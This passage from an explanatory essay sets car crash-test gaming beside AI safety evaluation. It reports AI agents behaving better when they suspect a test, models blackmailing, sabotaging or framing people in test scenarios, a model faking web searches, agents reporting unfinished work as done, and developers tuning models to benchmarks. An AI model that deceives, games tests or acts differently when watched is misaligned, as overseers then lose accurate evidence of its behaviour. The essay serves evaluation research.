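One remedy is to make test scenarios more like ordinary jobs. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard straight away. Alt therefore put one or two uneventful tasks before each hazard, wrote the instructions as a busy colleague would, and added mundane notes about the laboratory or household. Models rarely remarked that the environment was simulated, even though the camera images weren't photorealistic, so plausible tasks may matter more than realistic images.

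Testers also need to know which part of a scenario reveals that it is a test. The UK AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff using a coding agent to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). If a model would also find a task suspicious when a real user asked for it, its suspicion in the test isn't a distortion. Suspicion caused by an implausibly tidy file system is a distortion, because the model would rarely encounter one in real use.

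Making scenarios more realistic is only a partial remedy. Newer models are generally better at recognising tests, so a scenario that fools this year's models may not fool next year's. Realism also doesn't stop developers from training on similar scenarios. And the most severe scenarios are the hardest to disguise, because an agent doing ordinary work seldom has both a secret about its manager and a reason to use it.

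### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid much of the problem by building tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Then they counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

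They first measured in three ways how test-like the conversations seemed to GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model directly, searched the reasoning for suspicion of an alignment test, and searched it for thoughts about the oversight process, such as how a grader would judge the answer.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifies the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
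| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers the oversight process | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures. The traditional tests included private ones that the model was unlikely to have seen, so familiarity with published benchmarks can't explain the whole difference. The explanations accompanying the model's answers mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

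Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with what happened after release. When a misbehaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's.

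The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live product. A replay can produce an inaccurate forecast even when the model treats it as real.

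Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 of their colleagues' coding sessions. They gave this model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without those aids.

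Replays of ordinary work are still a poor way to find rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it. Replays also contain few of the attacks and temptations that a stress test is meant to supply. A test suite therefore needs invented scenarios to cover severe cases, and replays to check that its results have some relation to everyday behaviour.

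Another obstacle is that developers hold most of the recent records. Williams and colleagues repeated their study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outsider to notice a large discrepancy in a chatbot, though nobody has yet shown that public records work as well for agents.

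### Reading a score when the agent may be suspicious

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, but only 2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 60% of test runs and 5% of real jobs, it will do something harmful in 5.2% of test runs and 9.6% of real jobs. The published score would make it look almost twice as safe as it is.

A suite can limit this error by reporting runs in which the agent voices suspicion separately from the rest. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 runs without a severe act but voices suspicion in 40% of them. Only the other 1,800 runs are then evidence of how it behaves when unsuspecting, and the upper limit on its rate of severe acts rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the agent may have been suspicious in some of those 1,800 runs without writing it down. The suspicious runs may also come mainly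 from the harshest scenarios, which would make the rest an easier test.

Testers should also run a sample of scenarios twice, once as written and once with an added line saying that the scenario is a test. A large change in behaviour, like the one peralice found, would be a good reason to distrust the main score. No change would be weaker evidence of honesty, since the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

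After release, testers could compare the agent's test results with records of similar jobs in real use, which is the closest equivalent of driving the car on the road. As with Volkswagen, they could not tell the cause from a gap alone. They could make the same comparison for several agents, as the road tests included a BMW alongside the Volkswagens. If all the agents behaved worse in real use, the test scenarios would probably be too mild or too artificial. If only one did, testers could suspend its score, as they would for an undeclared change.

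Agent records are much harder to interpret than readings from an exhaust analyser. A car emits measurable gas throughout every trip, but an agent may complete thousands of harmless jobs between failures. As with ranking failures from logs, the comparison would work best for common failures, such as reporting unfinished work as done.

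## Tuning the product to pass the test

A car that has no way of detecting a test can still earn a score that misleads buyers, if its manufacturer strengthens the parts that the test loads and leaves similar parts alone. Several manufacturers did this after 2012, when IIHS introduced its small overlap test, which loads only one front corner of the car.

### How manufacturers strengthened the front corner

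IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles between the start of the test and June 2016, and that nearly three-quarters of these vehicles then earned a good rating.

IIHS engineers studied how they had done it. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, describe three strategies:

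- Reinforce the cabin, so that the wheel and the barrier push less far into it.
- Make the structure behind the front wing absorb energy.
- Add parts at the front corner that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, so that it glances off.

Every redesign reinforced the cabin, about a third added parts to catch the barrier, and two changed the structure behind the wing. The engineers compared eight models before and after their redesigns and found that intrusion had fallen by 6 to 45 cm. It fell most in the models with the most changes.

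These strategies had side effects. Cars with heavily reinforced cabins stopped more abruptly. Cars that glanced off the barrier lost less speed, but their dummies moved further towards the door. In three cases the manufacturer hadn't adjusted the belts and airbags enough to compensate, and the risk of injury was higher than before the redesign, even though less of the car had pushed into the cabin.

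The changes also added weight, usually a modest amount. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that Porsche engineers said they had added 110 pounds (50 kg) to the Cayenne specifically for this test. Extra metal raises manufacturing costs and fuel consumption, so a manufacturer has a reason to put it only where the barrier will hit.

### The same crash on the passenger's side

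IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, and its staff began to notice cars with extra structure only on that side. In *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, Mays (2015) asked the major manufacturers whether they had done this. Honda said it protected both sides equally. Fiat Chrysler said it designed for real-world safety, not other people's tests, and Toyota called the information proprietary.

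In 2016 IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings into the same barrier on the passenger's side. Before the crashes, engineers removed the bumper covers and compared the structures on the left and right.

| Model | Left and right structures | Passenger-side result | What happened on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Looked the same | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
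| 2015 Buick Encore | Looked the same | Acceptable | Almost identical structural result, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Looked the same | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Looked the same | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Looked different | Marginal | 10 inches (25 cm) more intrusion; the door-hinge pillar tore off |
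| 2014 Subaru Forester | Looked the same | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Looked different | Poor | 13 inches (33 cm) more intrusion; the door opened |

On the RAV4, the cause was visible with the bumper cover off. Toyota had tied the left end of the bumper into the main rail behind it, but not the right end. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, and IIHS thought their manufacturers had probably used a stronger material, or steel a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side only. An inspector couldn't have seen such a difference, so IIHS had to crash the cars to find out.

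Some of the differences had innocent causes. The mounts for the steering column and pedals can brace the driver's footwell, and the passenger's side has no equivalent. IIHS thought the small gaps in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests, which is fairly consistent with Honda's assurance. But four of the seven models had a clear structural gap, and Mueller and Nolan (2016) concluded in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* that greater intrusion was the main reason for the lower passenger-side results.

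IIHS also crashed a CR-V and a RAV4 on the passenger's side in its older moderate overlap test. Both did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned a good rating. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, had expected this. Manufacturers sell many of the same designs in countries where the driver sits on the right and testers crash that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so only the left side had to pass it. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4 was lopsided in the small overlap test and not in the moderate one, which fits this explanation.

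### A shortcut that IIHS had encouraged

IIHS didn't accuse anyone of cheating. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said that IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Many of the cars were designed before the test existed, and a full redesign was years away. Cars on the road always have a driver but often have no front passenger. *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* (Meier, 2016) quotes a statement in which Toyota gave the same reason, saying it had chosen to improve the driver's side immediately instead of waiting to re-engineer both sides.

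This was a sensible choice in the short term, but it left front passengers with weaker protection than buyers might infer from the rating. More than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes of all kinds in the United States in 2014. IIHS had told manufacturers that it expected equal protection once they designed a car from scratch, but its test gave them no reason to provide it.

IIHS started rating the passenger's side in October 2017, and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award, the 2018 Top Safety Pick+. Of the first 13 midsize cars rated, ten earned a good rating, one acceptable and two marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None had a poor or marginal structure. The Mazda 6 still had 9 inches of intrusion on the passenger's side, compared with 5 on the driver's, but its belts and airbags protected the dummy well.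 Airbags were now the most common problem. In the Chevrolet Malibu and the Volkswagen Passat, the passenger dummy's head slid off the front airbag and hit the dashboard.

Mueller thought that some manufacturers had reacted to the 2016 study, when IIHS warned that it might add such a test. The midsize cars were newer than the SUVs and of a different type, so they might have done better anyway. Small SUVs make a fairer comparison. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven earned a good passenger-side rating in a later round. Pickups improved more slowly. By March 2019 IIHS had tested 11 on the passenger's side and rated one poor and five marginal, according to Automotive World.

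Cars that did well in IIHS's small overlap test, which strikes the front corner, could still do badly in a different crash. In *NHTSA Oblique Crash Test Results*, Saunders, Parent and Ames hit models with good or acceptable small overlap ratings with a heavy moving barrier at a 15-degree angle, covering 35% of the front. Over nine crashes, the average predicted risk of serious brain injury was 53% for the dummy nearer the impact and 87% for the one further away, using a newer criterion based on how fast the head rotates. Under the older head injury criterion, the nearer dummy's risk was below 2% in every crash, so the predicted risk depends heavily on the criterion used. The series included no unmodified cars for comparison, so it can't show whether the small overlap redesigns had helped.

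### One truck with two cabs

IIHS had already found a similar gap between two versions of the same vehicle. It usually tests the body style that sells best, which for Ford's 2015 F-150 pickup was the crew cab, with four full doors. Then, according to TFLtruck (2015), the trade paper Automotive News pointed out that the crew cab had steel bars to keep the front wheels out of the cabin and the other cabs didn't. IIHS decided to also crash the extended cab, which has two smaller rear doors.

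IIHS (2015) reported that the crew cab earned a good rating, while the extended cab earned a marginal rating overall and a poor one for structure. In the extended cab, the footwell and brake pedals moved back by 10 to 13 inches (25 to 33 cm) and the steering column by nearly 8 inches (20 cm). The dummy's head barely touched the airbag before sliding off and hitting the instrument panel. Yet NHTSA, which tests the full width of the front, had given every cab version five stars for frontal protection.

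Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had started with the crew cab because that version accounted for 83% of the F-150's retail sales. Toyota had a similar reason for starting with the driver's side, but Zuby criticised Ford more harshly, saying its choice "shortchanges buyers" who assumed that the two cabs offered the same protection. He may have been harsher because Ford had redesigned the F-150 for 2015, three years after the test began, whereas Toyota was modifying an old design.

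Ford added what IIHS calls "wheel blockers" to the 2016 extended cab, which then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *2016 Ford F-150*. IIHS also began testing the two most popular versions of each large pickup, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Status Report*. An AI company could create the same gap by training its best-known model against a test suite and selling a smaller, cheaper model under the same brand.

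### Training an agent on something like the test

The closest parallel in AI is Anthropic's effort to stop its models from blackmailing Kyle, the fictional executive. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several training datasets by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on each. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

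The researchers first tried training the model on scenarios much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an agent a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent behaved properly and trained the model on those. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

Next they kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses by giving Claude extra instructions while it wrote the examples, such as to be transparent and to think carefully about the role of AI agents. They removed these instructions before training. The agent behaved properly in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new set. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

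The last dataset looked quite different from the test. In it, users had ordinary conversations with the model and asked for advice about a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal. The model wasn't acting as an agent and had nothing to gain. Training on this dataset still worked as well as training on the largest set of agent scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

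| Training data | Similar to the test? | Size, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | | 22% |
| Agent scenarios, proper behaviour | Yes | 30 million | 15% |
| Agent scenarios, with ethical reasoning | Yes | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Agent scenarios, with ethical reasoning, larger set | Yes | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | No | 3 million | About 1% |

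Kutasov and colleagues report in their introduction that the advice dataset cut the rate to zero, but their later comparisons imply about 1%. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Without that final step, the rate was 19%, so training on unfamiliar material isn't enough on its own.

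The three scenarios didn't distinguish between the last two datasets in the table, but a broader automated assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour did. The model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out measures. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

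One released model followed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the agent scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic hadn't trained on those scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the models differed in many other ways.

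Even the advice result may be partly due to tuning. The researchers tried many versions of their datasets and could see how each one scored on the same three scenarios. Picking the best version is a mild form of tuning, much like Meta's choice among its private models, although the training data contains no test scenarios. The broader assessment is therefore better evidence, but Anthropic designed that too.

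Kutasov and colleagues also found that a very small change, giving the AI in the story a name other than Claude, made Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave significantly more often in the research scenario. They suspect that safety training had mostly shaped the Claude character, and that under another name the model fell back on what it had read about AIs in fiction. This variant matters in practice because companies often give their agents other names.

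### Coding agents on altered tasks

Most other evidence of tuning comes from tests of ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two coding agents succeeded less often on slightly altered versions of 89 familiar programming tasks than on the originals. An alteration might require lowercase filenames. The success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

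These drops are consistent with tuning, but the altered tasks may also have been harder. If the changes would have lowered any agent's score by 13 points, they would explain all of DeepSeek's drop and leave fewer than 3 points of Kimi's unexplained. To rule out added difficulty, testers would need an agent that couldn't have trained on the original tasks.

There is more direct evidence that Kimi had been exposed to parts of another test, whose automatic grader checks some rules that the instructions never mention. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such a hidden rule while solving 9 of the 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi listed the exact vocal ranges that the grader checks. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges, so that example is weak evidence by itself. It is harder to explain why the model kept following a hidden rule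 after Schaeffer and Räuker, who carried out an earlier audit, had edited the task to contradict it.

Sometimes the test itself ends up in the training data. After seeing a few solved problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved the next one and then wrote out others it hadn't been shown, including the official solutions and even a spelling mistake. It reproduced 96% of the set in this way. The model's average score across 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four models tested. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest. This penalty is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them. A leak also doesn't prove that a developer trained on the test deliberately, because people copy popular tests all over the web.

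Gains from training on one test can fail to transfer to another, even when no test questions leak into the training data. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) examined small language models trained to work out what other people believe. Their scores rose steadily on the kinds of question they practised but did not improve on a different test of the same skill.

But the gains from training aren't always narrow. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a trained coding agent improved on all six benchmarks it was tested on, four of which came out after the training data was collected. It gained between 7.6 and 20 percentage points on those four, compared with 4.7 and 14.6 points on the two most like its training. Some of these gains amount to only a few extra tasks, but memorising old answers couldn't have produced the gains on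 the newer benchmarks.

### Telling tuning from improvement

The same high score can come from fraud, narrow tuning or real improvement. Fraud means misrepresenting the product or the test, as Daihatsu did when it notched the door linings of its test cars. Toyota tuned the RAV4 narrowly but didn't misrepresent it. Customers got the same structure that IIHS crashed, and it protected the driver. The 2016 Tucson was a real improvement, because the previous model had earned a poor small overlap rating and the new one protected people in both front seats.

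Testers who buy the product as ordinary customers can detect an altered specimen but not narrow tuning, because the RAV4 sold to customers would also pass the driver-side test. To detect tuning, testers need to check whether the improvement carries over to a variant that the developer hasn't prepared for.

A worse result on the variant isn't enough, since the variant may simply be harder. It is better to compare the product before and after the developer's changes. In this invented example, two agents start with the same failure rates and their developers then train them:

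| | Published scenarios, before | Published scenarios, after | New variants, before | New variants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 2% | 24% | 21% |
| Agent B | 20% | 6% | 24% | 9% |

A fails about a third as often as B on the published scenarios but more than twice as often on the variants. A's failure rate fell by 18 points on the published scenarios and only 3 on the variants, so about a sixth of the improvement carried over. With 500 runs for each figure, those 3 points could be due to chance. B's improvement carried over completely. B still fails 4 points more often on the variants than on the published scenarios, but both agents had that gap from the start.

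The result depends on which variants testers choose. An agent with a fairly narrow fix may still pass if testers change only the names in a scenario. But if they change everything, they may be testing something the developer never tried to improve, just as nobody expects a stronger front corner to help in a rear-end crash. Testers could reasonably choose variants that users would assume the score covers. For example, most people who read that an agent won't blackmail a manager would also expect it not to frame one for a crime.

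Coding researchers have two useful ways to build variants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows the agent tests that check each feature of a program separately, and uses hidden tests to check the same features in combination, as a user would need them. An agent that wrote code only to satisfy the visible tests will tend to fail the hidden ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends holding back whole environments from training, not just tasks. In a safety suite, an agent trained in a simulated bank should therefore also be tested in a simulated hospital or law firm.

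Testers should also ask developers whether they trained on scenarios resembling those in the test suite, and publish the answer. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily, so outsiders know to be cautious about Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate.

### When tuning is what the test is for

There is a good argument that manufacturers should tune their cars to the test. IIHS can't order anyone to build a safer car, so its test saves lives only if manufacturers change their designs to pass it. Whether the engineers were thinking about safety or the rating makes no difference to a driver. On this view, reinforcing only the driver's side was a partial success, because drivers got better protection years sooner and IIHS could then ask for the same on the passenger side.

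The argument works because small overlap crashes are common, so a fix is worth having even if it helps in no other crash. The blackmail scenario, by contrast, is very unlikely to arise in real use, so training an agent to behave well only in that scenario has almost no direct benefit. Nearly all the value of such training would have to come from better behaviour in other situations, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it didn't help there.

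Other scenarios, like crashes at the front corner of a car, do occur in real use. Agents that pay bills will meet forged invoices, so a developer who trains an agent to check for them removes a real danger, even if nothing else improves. Kutasov and colleagues make a similar exception, since they think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. But if a known trick accounts for 10% of attacks, an agent that resists only that trick stops at most 10% of them. Even that benefit may not last, because attackers, unlike the trees and utility poles that cars hit, can respond to a new defence by switching to another trick.

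Tuning can also do harm. Three of the redesigned cars had a higher risk of injury than before. Similarly, an agent trained heavily to resist invoice fraud might refuse to pay genuine bills, which would only be revealed by measuring how well it does its ordinary tasks.

Narrow tuning undermines an agent's score more than a car's. The RAV4's rating was still accurate for driver-side crashes, because that side had been reinforced with steel. But people use an agent's blackmail score as evidence of how it behaves in general, and training on that scenario makes the score much weaker evidence of that. Once a developer has trained on a scenario, testers should keep it only to check that the old fault hasn't returned, and base broader safety claims on scenarios the developer hasn't seen.

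## People and conditions the tests left out

A manufacturer can pass a crash test without tuning the car to it and still sell a car that protects some people badly, because each dummy represents only one kind of body. In US frontal ratings, the driver dummy has almost always represented an average man. Women, children, older people and back-seat passengers have fared worse in some real crashes, although the choice of dummy explains only part of this.

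### How an average man became the standard

Today's frontal crash-test dummies grew out of US Air Force research on ejection seats and parachutes, as Jermakian (2022) explains in *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*. Few women flew or parachuted at the time, so the researchers worked from men's bodies. Engineers first modelled the Hybrid III dummy on an average man, then scaled it up to represent a large man and down to represent a very small woman. The female dummy has a woman's dimensions and pelvis but is otherwise largely a smaller copy of the male one.

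Euro NCAP set an injury limit in the same way. Ellway and colleagues report that it took the original chest compression limit for full marks, 22 mm for the average man, and scaled it down to 18 mm for the small woman. This assumes that a woman's ribcage behaves like a small man's.

American men have also grown heavier since the 1970s, so the Hybrid III, though still of average height for a man, now weighs less than the average American man and about the same as the average woman. No frontal dummy represents an average-sized woman, so Jermakian considers the male dummy the best available tool for representing a typical person of either sex.

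In the Federal Register (2023), NHTSA describes its choice of dummies as a "bookend" approach, with an average man at one end and a small woman at the other. NHTSA presumably reasons that a car that protects both will protect most people in between. An average woman falls between them in size, but women's necks, collarbones and pelvises also differ from men's in shape.

In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) compared average-sized female and male dummies to see whether results for one sex could stand in for the other. The tests were run at 16 km/h (10 mph) with seats from the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4, which had protected women's and men's necks differently in real crashes. The dummies responded noticeably differently, and the results for one were a poor guide to the other. Most car models protect men better against whiplash, but some protect women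 better, so testers can't simply adjust the male result to get the female one. The experiment covered only two seats in a mild rear impact and is weak evidence about frontal crashes.

### Airbags designed for an unbelted man

In the 1990s, people died because airbags were designed for an average-sized man. When the US government wrote its airbag requirements in 1984, only about one American in seven wore a seat belt. Standard No. 208 therefore required cars to protect an unbelted, average-sized male dummy in a 30 mph crash into a wall. An unbelted man keeps moving forward when the car stops. The airbag had to fill before he reached the wheel or dashboard, so manufacturers made it inflate very fast and with great force.

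That was dangerous for anyone already close to the airbag. Short drivers sit near the wheel, and hard braking throws an unbelted child towards the dashboard before the impact. A rear-facing baby seat in the front puts the baby's head a few inches from the airbag cover. NHTSA counted more than 290 people killed by airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were children or babies. More than 80% of the people killed were unbelted or wrongly restrained. Airbags saved many times more people than they killed, but most of those killed would otherwise have survived such mild crashes.

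NHTSA required warning labels and urged parents to put children in the back. In March 1997 it let manufacturers replace the wall crash with unbelted dummies with a gentler test, and they reduced the power of their airbags by roughly 20% to 35%. Nearly 90% of the airbag deaths happened in vehicles built before 1998. In May 2000 NHTSA rewrote the standard and cut the top speed of the unbelted test from 30 to 25 mph. Under the new standard, manufacturers phased in airbags between 2003 and 2006 that stay off or inflate gently when a child or small adult is too close.

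The new rules required tests with child dummies and the small female dummy. The Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* (2025) lists frontal crash tests and static tests as the small female dummy's two uses under the standard. In the static tests, engineers place the dummy close to an airbag in a stationary car and set off the airbag.

The old standard was worse for children than a test that ignored them would have been, because it pushed manufacturers towards airbags powerful enough to kill them. A test suite for agents could have a similar effect. For example, if it rewarded agents for rejecting suspicious messages, developers might build agents that treat clumsy English as a sign of fraud, harming honest users who write that way.

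### Three estimates of the gap for women

News reports often state that women are 73% more likely than men to be injured in a head-on crash, as McMurray and McAvoy (2025) do in *Car-crash injury risks are higher for women*. The figure comes from *Automobile injury trends in the contemporary fleet* (Forman, Poplin and colleagues, 2019). It refers more narrowly to the odds of a serious injury in frontal crashes, which were 73% greater for belted women than for belted men, as Samarrai (2019) explains in *Study*.

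Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When an injury is rare, 73% greater odds mean nearly 73% greater risk. If 2% of men were seriously injured, about 3.4% of women would be. The risk rises less when the injury is more common. If 20% of men were injured, about 30% of women would be, so their risk would be only about 50% higher.

Researchers at NHTSA and IIHS have since made their own estimates. All three teams used statistical models to compare women with otherwise similar men, but each team controlled for a different set of factors. In the table, a moderate injury is level 2 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, one level below serious.

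| Study | People compared | Differences the researchers adjusted for | Women's odds in frontal crashes, compared with men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forman and colleagues | Belted occupants | Change of speed, age, height, body mass index, age of the car | Serious or worse: 73% higher |
| Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (NHTSA) | Occupants in any seat, belted or not | Up to 23 factors, including vehicle weights | Moderate or worse: 46% higher. Serious or worse: 16% higher, which could be chance |
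| Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* (IIHS) | Belted drivers | Similar factors, plus crash-test rating, type of crash and how well the vehicles matched | Moderate or worse: 123% higher. Serious or worse, excluding arms and legs: about equal |

The 73% figure compares people whose vehicles went through the same change of speed, but those vehicles could be as different as a hatchback and a pickup. IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) reports that more than 20% of the men had crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. Men also tended to drive heavier vehicles within each class. When one vehicle hit another from the side or behind, men were more often driving the striking vehicle, whose driver is less likely to be hurt.

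Brumbelow and Jermakian therefore repeated their frontal analysis using only crashes where differences in vehicle size would have mattered little, such as single-vehicle crashes and collisions between similar vehicles. In the original analysis, women were about three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury and twice as likely to have a serious one. In the restricted analysis, they were still about twice as likely to have a moderate injury, but the gap in serious head and trunk injuries disappeared. This last result is fairly imprecise, as the data are consistent with anything from 44% lower odds for women to 70% higher.

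The IIHS estimate for moderate injuries is larger than NHTSA's, even though IIHS matched the crashes more closely. The two estimates may not conflict, since their margins of error overlap and IIHS counted only belted drivers. Both organisations found the clearest gap between women and men in leg injuries. NHTSA estimates that women have 62% higher odds than men of at least a moderate leg injury in a frontal crash, and 128% higher odds for the foot and ankle.

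NHTSA found that women had a higher risk in 26% of 150 models, a figure that doesn't measure how much greater the risk was. The models are statistical calculations, not cars. Craig and colleagues paired 25 kinds of injury with six types of crash, and women had significantly higher odds in 39 of the 150 pairings, while men had significantly higher odds in none. If the sexes were equally at risk, chance alone would produce about four such results for each. Many of the calculations overlap, so the 39 results aren't all separate discoveries, but a split of 39 to zero is hard to explain by chance.

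Whether researchers should adjust for vehicle type depends on what they want to know. The adjusted figure shows how a woman's body responds in the same crash, which is what a dummy designer needs. A woman judging her safety in a small car needs the unadjusted figure, because being hit by a pickup is part of the danger she faces. Jermakian argues that crash tests can't solve that part of the problem and that automatic braking and limits on speeding would help more.

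The gap between women's and men's risk of dying in a crash has narrowed in newer cars. In the same crash, women in the front seats of 1960–2009 models were 18.3% more likely to die than men, according to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for 2010–2020 models and 2.9% for those from 2015 onwards. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) found a larger gap of about 12% in crashes from 2010 to 2020, but that estimate is for age 25, when the difference between the sexes is wider, and many of the cars in those crashes would have been old. The improvement suggests that changes made to protect a male dummy helped women at least as much as men, which is a good reason not to assume that every gap comes from the dummy.

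### Older people in milder crashes

Age makes a bigger difference than sex. NHTSA has estimated that the risk of dying in a given crash rises by about 3.1% with each year of age. Compounded over 40 years, that makes a 65-year-old about 3.4 times as likely to die as a 25-year-old. Women were on average 17% more likely to die than men of the same age, equivalent to about five years of ageing, and the difference was much smaller among the elderly.

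Ellway and colleagues report that older occupants have about twice the injury risk of younger ones, and that many of their injuries happen in common, fairly mild crashes. A severe test can miss this problem, because a belt that holds a middle-aged man firmly in a 40 mph crash may break an 80-year-old's ribs in a slower one.

Better car design has also helped the ribs least. Forman and colleagues found that the odds of a serious injury were 55% lower in cars from 2009 onwards than in older ones, but they found no significant improvement for breastbone injuries or serious rib fractures.

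### How the back seat fell behind

The Cornell study showed that the back seat was much safer than the front in the 1950s. *Factors contributing to serious and fatal injuries in belted rear-seat occupants* (Jermakian, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) reports that better protection in the front has since reduced that advantage. *Development of Rear-Seat Occupant Safety Metrics* (Edwards, Jagtap and Jermakian) reports that researchers now consider the back seat less safe than the front, especially for older adults.

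Seat belts account for much of the change. By 2008 the front belts in all new US cars had pretensioners, which pull the belt tight at the start of a crash, and load limiters, which let some of it out before the force on the chest gets too high. US frontal tests had no dummy in the back seat, so manufacturers had less reason to fit these devices there. Euro NCAP began rating the back seat in frontal crashes in 2015, and by 2020 almost all European models had both devices in the back.

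Edwards and colleagues crashed 32 vehicles from the US market with the small-woman dummy in the back seat. Seventeen had standard rear belts, 14 had both devices and one had only a load limiter.

| Measurement | Standard belts | Belts with both devices |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the shoulder belt | 6.0–8.3 kN | 3.4–5.5 kN |
| Head injury criterion | 433–1,393 | 222–598 |
| Neck tension | 1.6–4.3 kN | 1.6–3.2 kN |
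| Chest compression | 20–43 mm | 20–41 mm |

The better belts reduced the force on the dummy and generally lowered its head and neck readings. The chest readings barely changed, which was odd because real back-seat passengers most often suffer serious injuries to the chest. The dummy measures chest compression at one point on the breastbone, and a belt lying higher on the chest produces a lower reading there. Edwards and colleagues used a pressure mat to correct for the belt's position, and the chest readings then followed the belt forces as expected. Putting a dummy in the back seat wouldn't have been enough without this correction, because a car could have got a good chest reading just because its belt lay higher on the chest.

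### A dummy modelled on women

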